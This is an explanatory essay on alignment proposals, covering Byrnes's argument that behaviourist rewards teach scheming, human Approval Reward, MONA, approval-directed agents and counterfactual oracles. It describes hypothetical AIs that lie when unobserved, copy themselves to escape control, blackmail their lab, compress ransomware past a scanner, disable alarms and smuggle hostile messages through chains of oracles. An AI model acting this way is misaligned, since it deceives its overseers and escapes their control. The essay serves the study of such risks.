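Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He took the name from a school of psychology that studied what animals do and rejected talk of what they think or feel. Examples include points in a video game and the score that a trained model gives a chatbot's reply. Approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles usually have behaviourist rewards. The agent's rating depends on its proposal, and the oracle's reward, −(F − o)², depends on its answer and the recorded fact.

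A *thought-dependent* reward also takes into account what happens inside the agent. Textbooks give few examples besides curiosity, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes alignment harder. But he believes the human brain uses thought-dependent rewards for much of social life and morality.

### Lying and getting caught

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that behaviourist rewards will eventually make a brain-like learner scheme, meaning it will act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do great harm. A learner that behaves well for ever only because it never finds such a chance still counts as scheming.

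If designers penalize a learner for lying and catch every lie, the penalties fit "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad" equally well. In practice the designers will miss some lies, and then "getting caught lying is bad" fits better.

Suppose a lie earns the learner 1 point if nobody notices and loses it 10 if somebody does, and auditors notice 80% of lies. A learner that treats all lies alike will settle on a value of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8. It seems to have learned to dislike lying, but its estimate is 8.8 points too low after an unnoticed lie and 2.2 too high after a noticed one. A learner that can tell in advance which lies will go unnoticed can value them at 1 and the others at −10, and it will never be wrong. Correcting the errors therefore pushes the value function towards distinguishing lies that will be noticed from lies that won't.

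Byrnes doubts that a reinforcement learner will settle on "don't lie" just because it is the simpler rule. Reinforcement learners already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

Byrnes expects a taste for breaking rules undetected to grow into something worse. If a learner could secretly put a copy of itself on the internet, the copy could help it with almost any aim. It could buy computing power for a learner that wants to win games, hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great paper, or blackmail the laboratory for one that wants a high reward. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best strategy.

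Byrnes is also less hopeful about traps here than in his essay on process-based supervision. He argues that punishing failed escapes doesn't remove the wish to escape. A prisoner whom the guards had caught several times would still leave his cell during a riot if the guards were dead and the front door was open. Byrnes compares the learner to someone who buys a bad scone, concludes that this one was bad, and still likes good scones. In the same way, a learner that falls for a trap gets better at recognising traps.

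### What the critics changed

The most detailed criticism came in the comments on the post, evidently from Shah, since Byrnes's list of later changes thanks a "Rohin" for it. Shah argued that a reward covers what an agent did over some limited time T, so training should favour seizing power only if doing so increases reward within T, which is currently small. Byrnes replied that a planner's horizon isn't tied to its training in this way, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

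If credit stops at the end of each step, T is a single step, and a copy on a rented server would have to benefit the learner before it finished its email. Byrnes doesn't claim that the scheming argument settles this case. His main objection to MONA is still that it makes the AI less useful, and he describes accidental long-range desires only as something that might go wrong. Another commenter expected developers to lengthen T to a year or even ten years, because the most valuable tasks depend on long-term memory.

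Shah's other objection was about monitoring. Byrnes had written that AI assistants would never catch every lie, and Shah answered that they only need to be good enough that the learner can't systematically exploit their mistakes. The arithmetic above supports this. If the auditors miss 20% of lies at random, the learner can't tell in advance which ones they will miss, so its best estimate for every lie is −7.8. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that the learner would want to escape control if it were *sure* of getting away with it. Random misses could still teach it to want that, because it finds out afterwards which lies went unnoticed and were rewarded.

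He compares this to a small child who enjoys climbing and says he would like to go to space. The child's parents can easily stop him from going, but to stop him from wanting to, they would have to keep him off every hill and climbing frame.

*Physics of RL* studies a separate question, how often training produces a learner that thinks about its reward at all. It uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without it. More varied training favours the reasoning more strongly, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This supports the idea that a broadly trained learner will pay attention to what its judges notice, but it doesn't show that the learner will also hide a long-term plan.

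Chatbots trained on human ratings don't seem to want to launch coups. Byrnes thinks this is because that training is weak, adding little ability and tending to fail harmlessly, for instance by producing a model that repeats "bean". He is less reassured by newer training on problems with checkable answers, since the resulting models have often lied and cheated. His post sounds confident, but in *Self-dialogue* (Byrnes, 2025), a longer version from five months earlier, he wrote that the question had long confused him.

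### Approval Reward in people

Most people don't cheat their friends whenever it is safe, although their brains also learn from reward. Byrnes explains this with thought-dependent rewards. He imagines a button that would hurt aliens so far away that they could never affect him. Pressing it would still be unpleasant, because the thought of their suffering causes displeasure as real as that of stubbing his toe.

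*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a related drive, *Approval Reward*. People feel pleasure when friends, or people they look up to, seem to feel good about them, and displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about them. Imagining such reactions has a weaker version of the same effect. Byrnes thinks a robot whose designer secretly rewarded it for following rules would want somebody to notice that it followed them, but would not come to take pride in following them.

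He proposed a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024). It works roughly as follows, if Zoe is the other person:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to Zoe's face or voice and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of another person".
2. A Thought Assessor learns which concepts go with this signal, so that the thought of Zoe can switch it on when she is away.
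3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Any feeling active in the world model at that instant is therefore one that it associates with Zoe. A predictor that learned from the person's own feelings reads it as pleasure or displeasure.
4. The steering subsystem turns this reading into a reward. The reward has the same sign as Zoe's feeling if she counts as a friend and the opposite sign if she counts as an enemy, and it is larger if dealing with her feels important.

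As a rough formula:

reward = f × a × p

Here f runs from 1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy, a is the level of arousal that the thought of Zoe produces, and p is how pleased she seems. If Zoe is a friendly boss (f = 1, a = 0.9) and seems fairly displeased (p = −0.5), the reward is −0.45. If she is a friendly neighbour who matters less (a = 0.2) and seems equally displeased, the reward is −0.1.

This circuit would make people care about Zoe's feelings in general. Byrnes thinks it makes them care especially about her feelings towards them because it responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or tries to get their attention. At those moments, Zoe is usually thinking about them.

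Suppose an employee considers hiding a fault from Zoe, and the employee's value function gives the idea 0.3. Picturing how it would look to Zoe triggers a reward of −0.45. With a learning rate of 0.5, the idea's value falls to 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.45 − 0.3) = −0.075. Because the value is now negative, the employee drops the plan without trying it. An auditor's rating could correct her only after she had proposed it. In a note added in June 2026 to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes says that thinking about another person almost certainly brings a ground-truth reward of this kind, not just a learned estimate.

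An ordinary learner would soon unlearn such a reaction, since nothing bad happens when Zoe is away. In Byrnes's example, a learner that kept updating its fear of spiders would discover that unseen spiders cause no alarm, and could feel better by closing its eyes. He proposes that the brain uses these predictors all the time but corrects them only under the right conditions, such as when a real spider or person is present. People therefore don't gradually learn that betraying an absent friend is painless.

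He thinks people turn to this source of reward constantly, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and often feel pride when they do. This reward helps explain how someone can save for months to buy a car. Saving is unpleasant, but the saver enjoys picturing how friends would admire the plan.

### Which parts are neuroscience

Byrnes considers it "rock-solid" that the brain is divided into two subsystems and that it has innate detectors and predictors that learn from them. He feels good about his proposals on attention and on reading other people's feelings, though they were fairly new when he wrote. He considers the circuit that combines them into social drives much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

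Nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, which gives part of the first group wide support. Researchers also know of a small cluster of about 30,000 brainstem neurons that Byrnes thinks control arousal. But nobody has found the neurons that would signal "thinking of another person" or "friend or enemy", and he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. He cites Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free trapped companions, but only when they feel friendly towards them. The result fits his circuit, but he notes that rats might instead find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

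Psychologists have reached some of the same conclusions by other routes, though none of the work cited here identifies a brain circuit. Sznycer's *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019) reviews evidence that pride and shame evolved to manage how much other people value us. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's page *Pride* suggests that such feelings may give decision-making systems estimates of social consequences, which is close to the role Byrnes gives them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history.

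In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the view that people inherit mental machinery specialised for social rules, and prefers a cultural explanation. This criticism only partly applies to Byrnes, who thinks people inherit a drive for approval and learn the rules from whoever they admire. But if culture also supplied most of the motivation, a programmer would have less of an innate reward function to copy.

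### Approval Reward and Arthur compared

Christiano wanted approval to govern Arthur's internal decisions as well as its actions. Approval Reward is the closest natural equivalent anyone has described, but it differs in several ways.

| | Christiano's Arthur | A person with Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What approval applies to | Internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next | Thoughts in which the person pictures someone else's reaction |
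| Whose approval | Hugh's, after reflection and with help | That of friends and idols, as the person imagines them |
| Where the estimate comes from | A model of Hugh's ratings | The feeling that the person associates with the other at that instant |
| What it does | Decides the choice | Competes with other rewards, such as food and pain |
| If the judge would disapprove | Arthur chooses something else | The person chooses something else, or avoids the judge |

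Hugh's approval and a person's sense of how others would react can both stop a plan while it is only a thought. If Hugh would disapprove of looking for ways to trick him, Arthur doesn't start looking. A person can start looking whenever they don't think of how anyone else would react.

People also choose whose approval to seek. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and that someone whose friends dislike his interests may find new friends. Disapproval hurts, so people have a motive to neutralize it, and they can do so through each part of the formula. Seeing a critic as an enemy makes *f* negative, so his displeasure becomes pleasant. Deciding that he is unimportant brings *a* close to zero, and misreading his reaction changes *p*. Powerful people can also surround themselves with flatterers. This is specification gaming of a thought-dependent reward,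 and it happens in human brains, which are supposed to show how well such a reward works.

The drive is also weak in some people. Byrnes thinks that the sociopaths he has in mind have unusually low arousal, which would shrink a and therefore the whole reward. He connects this with the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths readily seek pity, which most people would find humiliating.

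### Attaching value to the concept of approval

A programmer could try to copy the human circuit, or she could leave it out and attach value directly to the concept "my overseer would approve of this" in the learner's world model. The value function would then favour any thought in which that concept was active. Credit assignment would no longer determine whether a good rating strengthened the wish for approval or the wish for a cheaper laser, because the programmer would already have chosen approval. Byrnes has a scheme of this general kind, which he calls a plan for "mediocre alignment".

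She would first have to find the concept in a world model that started out empty and so has no labels. Byrnes describes its contents as entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One way to search is to give the learner stories in which Hugh would approve and stories in which he wouldn't, record which parts of the world model are active in each, average the activity for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

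The choice of stories matters a lot. The world model might have one concept for what Hugh would approve of if he understood, and another for Hugh being pleased.

| Story | Hugh would approve if he understood | Hugh is pleased |
|---|---|---|
| An honest report of good news | 1 | 1 |
| An honest report of bad news | 1 | 0 |
| A report that hides a fault | 0 | 1 |
| The same report, after Hugh finds the fault | 0 | 0 |

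If the programmer compares only the first story with the last, the difference is 1 for both concepts. She would then reward pleasing Hugh as much as deserving his approval, and a successful cover-up would have the same value as honest bad news. If she uses all four stories, the difference is 1 for the first concept and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Even then, she hasn't separated approval from honesty. To do that, she would need stories about honest reports that Hugh wouldn't want, such as one that gives away a colleague's secret. In a real world model, she would have to think of everything else that tends to accompany approval.

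The concept can also change after she has found it. As the learner gets to know Hugh, it may start to distinguish what he approves of at a glance from what he would approve of after an hour's thought. The value would stay with whichever new concept kept the old connections. She could freeze that part of the world model, but then the learner could never understand Hugh better. She could repeat the search with the same stories every month, but a learner that already valued something else might interfere. Or she could do what Byrnes thinks the brain does and correct the concept only when a real overseer is present.

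Success would have a clear benefit, because a learner that valued Hugh's approval might accept the corrections he approved of, much as people accept a new aim if their friends would admire it. The cancer-curing AGI resists changes to its goal because they make a cure less likely. People often welcome changes in their own aims, and Byrnes thinks this is because their wishes about what to want come mostly from Approval Reward. But Byrnes adds that a wish to impress a real person at some future date gives an agent a reason to protect its aims, and that people have this wish too.

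### Why a learner might cheat its own conscience

A commenter on Byrnes's scheming post asked whether his argument also applies to thought-dependent rewards. A reward based on imperfect readings of thoughts still teaches "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", but getting away with it now includes faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that the argument applies to at least some thought-dependent rewards, such as curiosity, and that he hoped to work out whether it applies to others. Valuing a learned concept has a similar weakness, because a planner can search for plans that activate the concept without fitting it, as Turner warned about graders in general.

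Another commenter recommended a standard remedy from statistics, in which the reward function estimates its own uncertainty and subtracts, say, five standard deviations from each plan's score. A familiar plan with an estimated score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would get 0.6, while a strange plan with an estimate of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would get −0.5. Byrnes had objected that penalties for unfamiliar plans would also rule out original ideas. The commenter replied that the agent could test the strange plan safely on a small scale, reduce the uncertainty and then reconsider. This works only if the uncertainty is large wherever the estimate is badly wrong, and a planner could look for plans where it isn't.

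Byrnes has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. The details of how it works in humans are unsettled, and an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. It might care about other AIs but not about people. A commenter compared this to how people treat birds, which have real preferences that people ignore when deciding what to eat.

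A programmer could keep f positive, so the AI never regarded anyone as an enemy. But Byrnes suspects that an AI that had never felt spite might misread it in others, since in step 3 the agent uses its own feelings to interpret theirs. He tentatively suggests including spite at a very low level, or only during training. Programmers would also need trial and error to set the strengths of the drives, because people with a drive at either extreme tend to have serious psychological trouble, though no test environment matches the real world exactly.

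### Wanting results and caring how they come about

Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect a powerful AGI to have preferences about the distant future, rather than to care about approval alone, and he criticises people who think anyone can build one without such preferences. He thinks human aims combine these preferences with others. A person saving for a car, for example, wants the car in three months and also enjoys being someone who saves.

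He illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. The customer is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up with. But if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, his preference is about what happens along the way, and he is buying cheap entertainment.

"The humans will remain in control" is also a preference about what happens along the way. An AI that took over now and handed power back in fifty years would violate it, though it would satisfy "the humans will end up in control". Byrnes once outlined a paperclip-making AI that scores each plan on how well it fits "there will be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the two scores, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and picks a plan that does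 well on both.

Whether this works could depend on the formula that combines the scores for results and approval. If one plan scores 5 for results and 0.2 for approval, and an ordinary plan scores 0.7 on both, equal weights give averages of 2.6 and 0.7. The AI then chooses the first plan, and a cleverer planner could find one with an even higher score for results. If the AI instead judges each plan by the lower of its two scores, the first plan gets 0.2 and loses, however good its results would be. Under that rule, a low approval score is enough to reject a plan, so the rule depends entirely on the AI's estimate of what its overseer would approve of.

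## What each design gives up in usefulness

Suppose both designs work, so that the approval-directed learner cares only about the rating of its next proposal and the oracle cares only about its accuracy when nobody reads its answer. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Byrnes grants this for the approval-directed learner but suspects that it might still accomplish nothing significant. He calls this loss an *alignment tax*. If one company trains its AI only on audits while a rival builds the most powerful AI it can, the tax is the difference in ability between the two AIs.

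Byrnes acknowledged that the tax might be zero or negative for the AI systems of the time, which weren't very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes. He expected it to become very high for systems that are good at these things.

### What the auditor would have to know

In one of his examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes emailing the bolt manufacturer to ask at what temperature it tempers the steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can't tell unless she understands the state of the design and a good deal of aerospace engineering and metallurgy.

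The learner doesn't have the goal of making the airplane fly, so it proposes whatever the supervisor would rate highest. Many useless emails look reasonable, so her finding an email reasonable isn't enough. Byrnes concludes that the audit must be able to pick the one helpful proposal out of a thousand, or a million, that resemble it.

Suppose the auditor always recognises the helpful proposal but also gives top marks to 1% of the useless ones. Among 1,000 proposals, about ten useless ones tie with the helpful one. A learner that chooses at random from the top-rated proposals picks the helpful one about one time in ten. With a million proposals, it does so about one time in 10,000.

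The auditor could make fewer mistakes if she learned what the learner knows, but this takes a lot of time. Suppose the project takes a year, the learner makes 10,000 proposals and auditors check 100 of them. If each audit meant redoing a quarter of the work done so far, the average audit would take about six weeks, and all 100 would take about 12 years. An auditor who followed the project from its first day would learn the background only once, but she would be doing much of the project herself. Byrnes expects that if she were any less involved, the work would go worse than if she had run the project without the AI.

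### An overseer without the agent's memory

In an online discussion with Dai about a related problem, Christiano imagined an action that reliably leads to good results for reasons that are hard to discover. He found it plausible that people rely heavily on such regularities when they act intelligently. An overseer who approves only what she understands would not let the agent take the action. Helpers might eventually explain it to her, but by then the agent would be more capable and know of subtler actions that she didn't understand.

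Dai guessed that the problem was memory. The agent has learned from all its past training, while the overseer judges each action from the same fixed state of knowledge. He suggested giving the overseer access to the training data. Christiano thought this was a reason for hope but not a solution, because she might not be able to learn as much from the data as the agent had.

In a brain-like learner, the gap would keep growing, because its world model learns from the result of every email. After several hundred exchanges with suppliers, it might be able to tell from the wording of a reply whether that supplier will deliver late. An auditor who has read only a handful of the replies can't check that prediction.

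The overseer could approve an action simply because similar ones have worked before. Christiano replied that the agent might know something she doesn't about why they seemed to work. Suppose a man wants an AI to protect him from attack and rewards it whenever he seems not to have been attacked. The AI can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have alerted him. Dai pointed out that a person could make the same mistake without an AI, by trying various defences and sticking with one that happens to keep his alarm from detecting attacks. Christiano sees a difference because a person would find such a defence only by bad luck, whereas a powerful search can find it systematically.

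Christiano, who invented approval-directed agents, said that they are not competitive by default unless someone solves a problem like *informed oversight*, his term for letting the overseer know everything the agent knows. Byrnes largely agrees.

Dai also argued that an agent that predicts a complicated overseer needs more computation to evaluate each option than one with a simple reward function. If predicting her rating takes ten times as long, the agent can compare only 100 plans in the time the other compares 1,000. Christiano was less worried about the resources needed for the overseer herself during training, provided that she rates actions rarely enough.

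### Paying to find something out

Byrnes thinks audits would especially handicap a learner that needs information. In his example, an AI working on cheaper lidar says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and it proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure or already knows the answer and is asking because the request will look conscientious.

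Suppose that using the wrong limit would cost $10,000 in redesign. If the learner is 90% sure of the limit, the standard saves $1,000 on average and is worth buying. If it is 99% sure, the standard saves only $100 on average and isn't worth buying. The auditor can judge only by her own uncertainty. If she is 95% sure, she values the standard at $500 and approves the purchase in both cases. If she knows the rule from working with lasers, she may call the purchase a waste even when the learner needs it.

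The auditor's uncertainty is a poor guide to the learner's because the two know different things. The learner knows the project's history, while she has her own experience and more time to consider this one step. Byrnes says audits can at best produce an AI that asks for information when the auditor thinks it might need some. If she could read the learner's uncertainty from its internal workings, she could reward it for honest requests, but he assumes nobody has tools good enough for this.

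The problem is smaller within a step, because a high rating also rewards the learner for looking up what it doesn't know. But the learner has to buy the standard, which helps only with later steps, and the ratings for those steps don't reward the purchase.

### Move 37

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game. Top players at first took it for a blunder. Byrnes uses it as an example of an effective action that people don't understand, and argues that audits rule out such actions in the real world. Farquhar and colleagues accept the example and say the move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

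Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP and follows computer Go, questioned the example when he interviewed Lindner in 2025. When Lee returned to the board and saw the move, he thought hard about it and did not laugh, and commentators seemed to see some sense in it. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated the move low but one of the best players of the day might have rated it high. He thinks some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced are better examples, because they look wrong until someone plays out the next ten moves or so. That is a short way ahead in a game of about 200 moves, so an auditor with time to look that far could approve many of these too.

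Lindner concedes that myopic training would miss some exceptional moves. But he thinks it could take a program well past human level, because people are much better at judging ideas than at coming up with them. As a supervisor, he often reads research proposals that he recognises as excellent but would not have thought of himself. He doesn't claim that MONA could match what training on outcomes might achieve with luck or a well-specified reward.

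Filan proposed a test in which researchers train a Go program on the judgement of another program that plays about as well as a good amateur, then measure how far the trained program surpasses its judge. Lindner thought a graduate student could do it. The result would be relevant to move 37, where a Go player can see the whole board, but not to the bolt supplier, because the auditor of an airplane can't see the whole project.

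### Better audits and what they recover

Audits can be slow without delaying the AI's work because they are used only for training. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as possible sources of a rating. Christiano's helpers could also question the proposal on the auditor's behalf. Byrnes agrees that thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce the usefulness lost by ruling out moves that people can't follow, but he doesn't think they would eliminate the loss.

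The learner could also explain itself. Along with the email to the bolt supplier, it might give the auditor a page on how tempering affects metal fatigue and which part of the wing depends on the answer. Checking that argument would be much less work for her than reconstructing it. This seems to be the best answer to Byrnes's first example. But the learner can misreport the parts of the design that she hasn't seen. Farquhar and colleagues say that explanations don't undermine the argument for MONA but may make it easier to game a single step.

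*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* accepts that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise it. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so any strategy that wins more is better. Elsewhere, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in how people measure success, and people often can't tell which. In the paper's coding experiment, the ordinary learner's extra reward came from such a flaw.

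The MONA paper describes a hypothetical agent that learns to make money by using a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A scanner catches the malicious code at first, but ordinary training would reward the agent for compressing the code until the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns nothing unless the overseer sees some benefit in it. Measured in money, the alignment tax would include the lost ransomware profit.

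### Which questions an oracle can answer

A counterfactual oracle has no auditor, so its answers could be right for reasons no person can follow. But it can only be asked questions whose answers a program can score, because an oracle scored by a person would gain by persuading that person. For example, a program can score an answer to "What will the company earn?" but not to "What is the best plan for the company?"

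Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, described this restriction as the tradeoff for the design's safety. People can't ask whatever they like or hold a long conversation to clarify a question, and the answer may describe a world different from their own. He offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would be both safe and useful. Each oracle could run only once per episode and had to receive its score by the end of that episode.

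His own example shows how to get some advice from an oracle that only makes predictions. Suppose a funder has a million possible projects on AI safety and wants to know which team to support. She commits in advance that, if the oracle's answer is hidden, she will fund two random teams for a year and compare their results. The oracle names the team it predicts would beat the others most consistently. She still has to judge the teams' work, but she doesn't judge the oracle's answer.

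However, if the oracle can earn a score only when the random draw includes the team it named, scores will be rare when there are many candidates. Two draws from a million projects would produce a score in about two erasures per million, while two draws from ten candidates would produce one in about a fifth of erasures.

### Asking for work that people would have done

The best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to predict human work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* gives Dai the $350 prize in this category. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on an online AI alignment research forum over some future period. If the system hides the prediction, people write their posts as usual, and a program later scores how closely the prediction resembles the most popular ones. If the system shows the prediction, researchers can read the predicted posts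 without waiting for people to write them.

The method would work for newspapers, journals or any other text that people would have written. Another contestant, cousin_it, proposed that people commit to writing the most useful message they can to their past selves if the oracle has stayed silent for a week. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

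A counterfactual oracle that predicts people's future work gives them that work sooner, so its answers can't be much better than what they would have produced themselves in the period covered. People also have to do the work whenever its answer is erased. At an erasure rate of 1%, they do it once for every 99 times they get it from the oracle. This takes no extra effort if the work is posts they would have written anyway, but a commissioned book would need an author and a budget on standby.

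Hubinger proposed a way past the limit on human ability. After an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program compares her answer with the oracle's. This resembles Christiano's bootstrapping. Hubinger and Dai discussed whether the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make her answer to the main question easier to predict. Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when the system hides all of those smaller answers as well. Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand. If each question splits into ten and the splitting goes five levels deep, the bottom level alone has 100,000 questions.

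Asking for mathematical proofs is another way to get answers beyond human ability. One entry proposed asking the oracle for a proof of a famous unsolved theorem, written so that a proof-checking program could score it. Neither the question nor the score depends on what people can do, and reading a proof doesn't change whether it is valid. A reply to another entry pointed out that a proof can carry hidden messages in unnecessary steps. However, an oracle that works as intended has no reason to include such messages.

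The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list. William_S, who shared the prize for this oracle with Dai, suggested using it to criticise plans for building safe AI. People list possible objections, and the oracle picks one. They spend equal time on its choice and on another objection picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. This helps with judgement, which the counterfactual oracle can do only indirectly, but people have to think of the right objection first.

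### Where the predictions fail

A forecast of an event that people can influence may stop being useful once they read it, unlike a proof or a good argument on a forum. In one contest entry, the oracle predicts the transcript of a political debate so that a candidate can prepare. Once he has prepared, he will say different things and his opponent will reply differently, so the transcript is out of date. His staff therefore have to keep asking for new transcripts until he wins consistently or an erasure stops them.

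Comparing texts also needs a more complicated scorer than comparing profits, probably a trained model. Dai noted that the oracle might write text that attacks this model, and people might then have to use a simpler measure. Simpler measures are easier to protect but may miss what makes an essay good.

He also found that the oracle has no reason to predict an event that would destroy it or its scoring system, because the event would also prevent the score from arriving. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would destroy the scorer and a separate 5% chance of a milder one. The oracle would forecast the milder disaster correctly but put the chance of the worse one at zero, falsely reassuring people who relied on it. In a later comment, Dai noticed a partial remedy for deliberate attacks. The oracle can still predict a failed attack, and people can treat that as a sign that a successful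 one is possible.

A danger in predicting human work also came up in the discussion of *Contest*. If a hostile AI appeared during the period that the oracle was predicting, that AI might have written some of the text. An accurate prediction would then deliver its message to people in the present, even though the oracle had no bad intentions. Dai suggested instead predicting posts on a private forum where outsiders couldn't post.

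Cousin_it then showed that the message could travel much further back. Suppose people use a new oracle every day to predict a message from a week ahead. The message one oracle predicts may repeat what a later oracle said, which may itself repeat a message from a week after that. A chain of 52 such predictions would carry a hostile AI's message back a year. Armstrong gave him $150 for finding this flaw.

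At first cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers, which Dai thought too categorical. The two later worked out a remedy. If an erasure happens in an oracle that looks N days ahead, people stop using all oracles for N days, and insurance compensates the clients who have to wait. This breaks the chain, but the message can still travel back over a single oracle's N-day period. The remedy is also hard to enforce when several groups run their own oracles.

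### Competing with an unrestricted learner

An unrestricted learner earns reward for the result of a whole task, regardless of method. It can use knowledge that nobody else has, buy information it needs, and take actions that no one would have approved. This freedom also lets it find a way to disable an alarm or compress its ransomware.

| | Unrestricted learner | Approval-directed learner | Counterfactual oracle |
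|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Act over many steps | Act one approved kind of step at a time | Answer some questions |
| What limits its strategies | Its own ability | What an overseer and her helpers can recognise as good | What a program can score |
| What people have to supply | A measure of success | Audits | A record of what happened without its answer |

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger adds that doing nothing is perfectly safe in one sense but doesn't help, because it leaves everyone else's plans unchanged.

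Suppose a careful team using an unrestricted learner would finish in 12 months and its rival in 18. The team would still finish first if audits stretched its schedule to 15 months. But if they stretched it to 24, the rival would deploy an unaudited system six months earlier, and the team's audits would protect nobody from that system. A team that expects this has a reason to drop the audits in advance. If the audited learner could never finish the project, as Byrnes suspects, the rival would finish first however large the team's lead.

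The argument is strongest where people can measure success well. Where they can't, an unrestricted learner may only appear to do good work, and its developer may be better off with audits. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA today, except where developers can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them. Lindner pointed out that developers have already accepted a small loss of this kind, since training a chatbot on human ratings typically optimises one response at a time.

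A restricted system can be useful without matching an unrestricted one at everything. Hubinger counts helping with later alignment research as one way for a safe system to be useful, and Lindner hopes that MONA could automate some of that research. Dai's predicted forum posts would serve the same purpose. But developers still face commercial pressure to skip the audits, because they would get the extra ability immediately, while the harm from a hidden exploit may come later and fall on other people.

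The oracle faces more pressure than the approval-directed learner because many customers want a system that acts. Dai's contest entries included a way to build such a system from an oracle. The oracle would predict which action a committee of people would recommend, and a machine would carry out that action immediately. The committee could recommend asking about the consequences of several options before choosing one, which would let the whole system plan. Cousin_it's weekly message could also recommend actions, and Dai noted that his own version differed mainly in removing the person who would read the advice before anyone acted on it.
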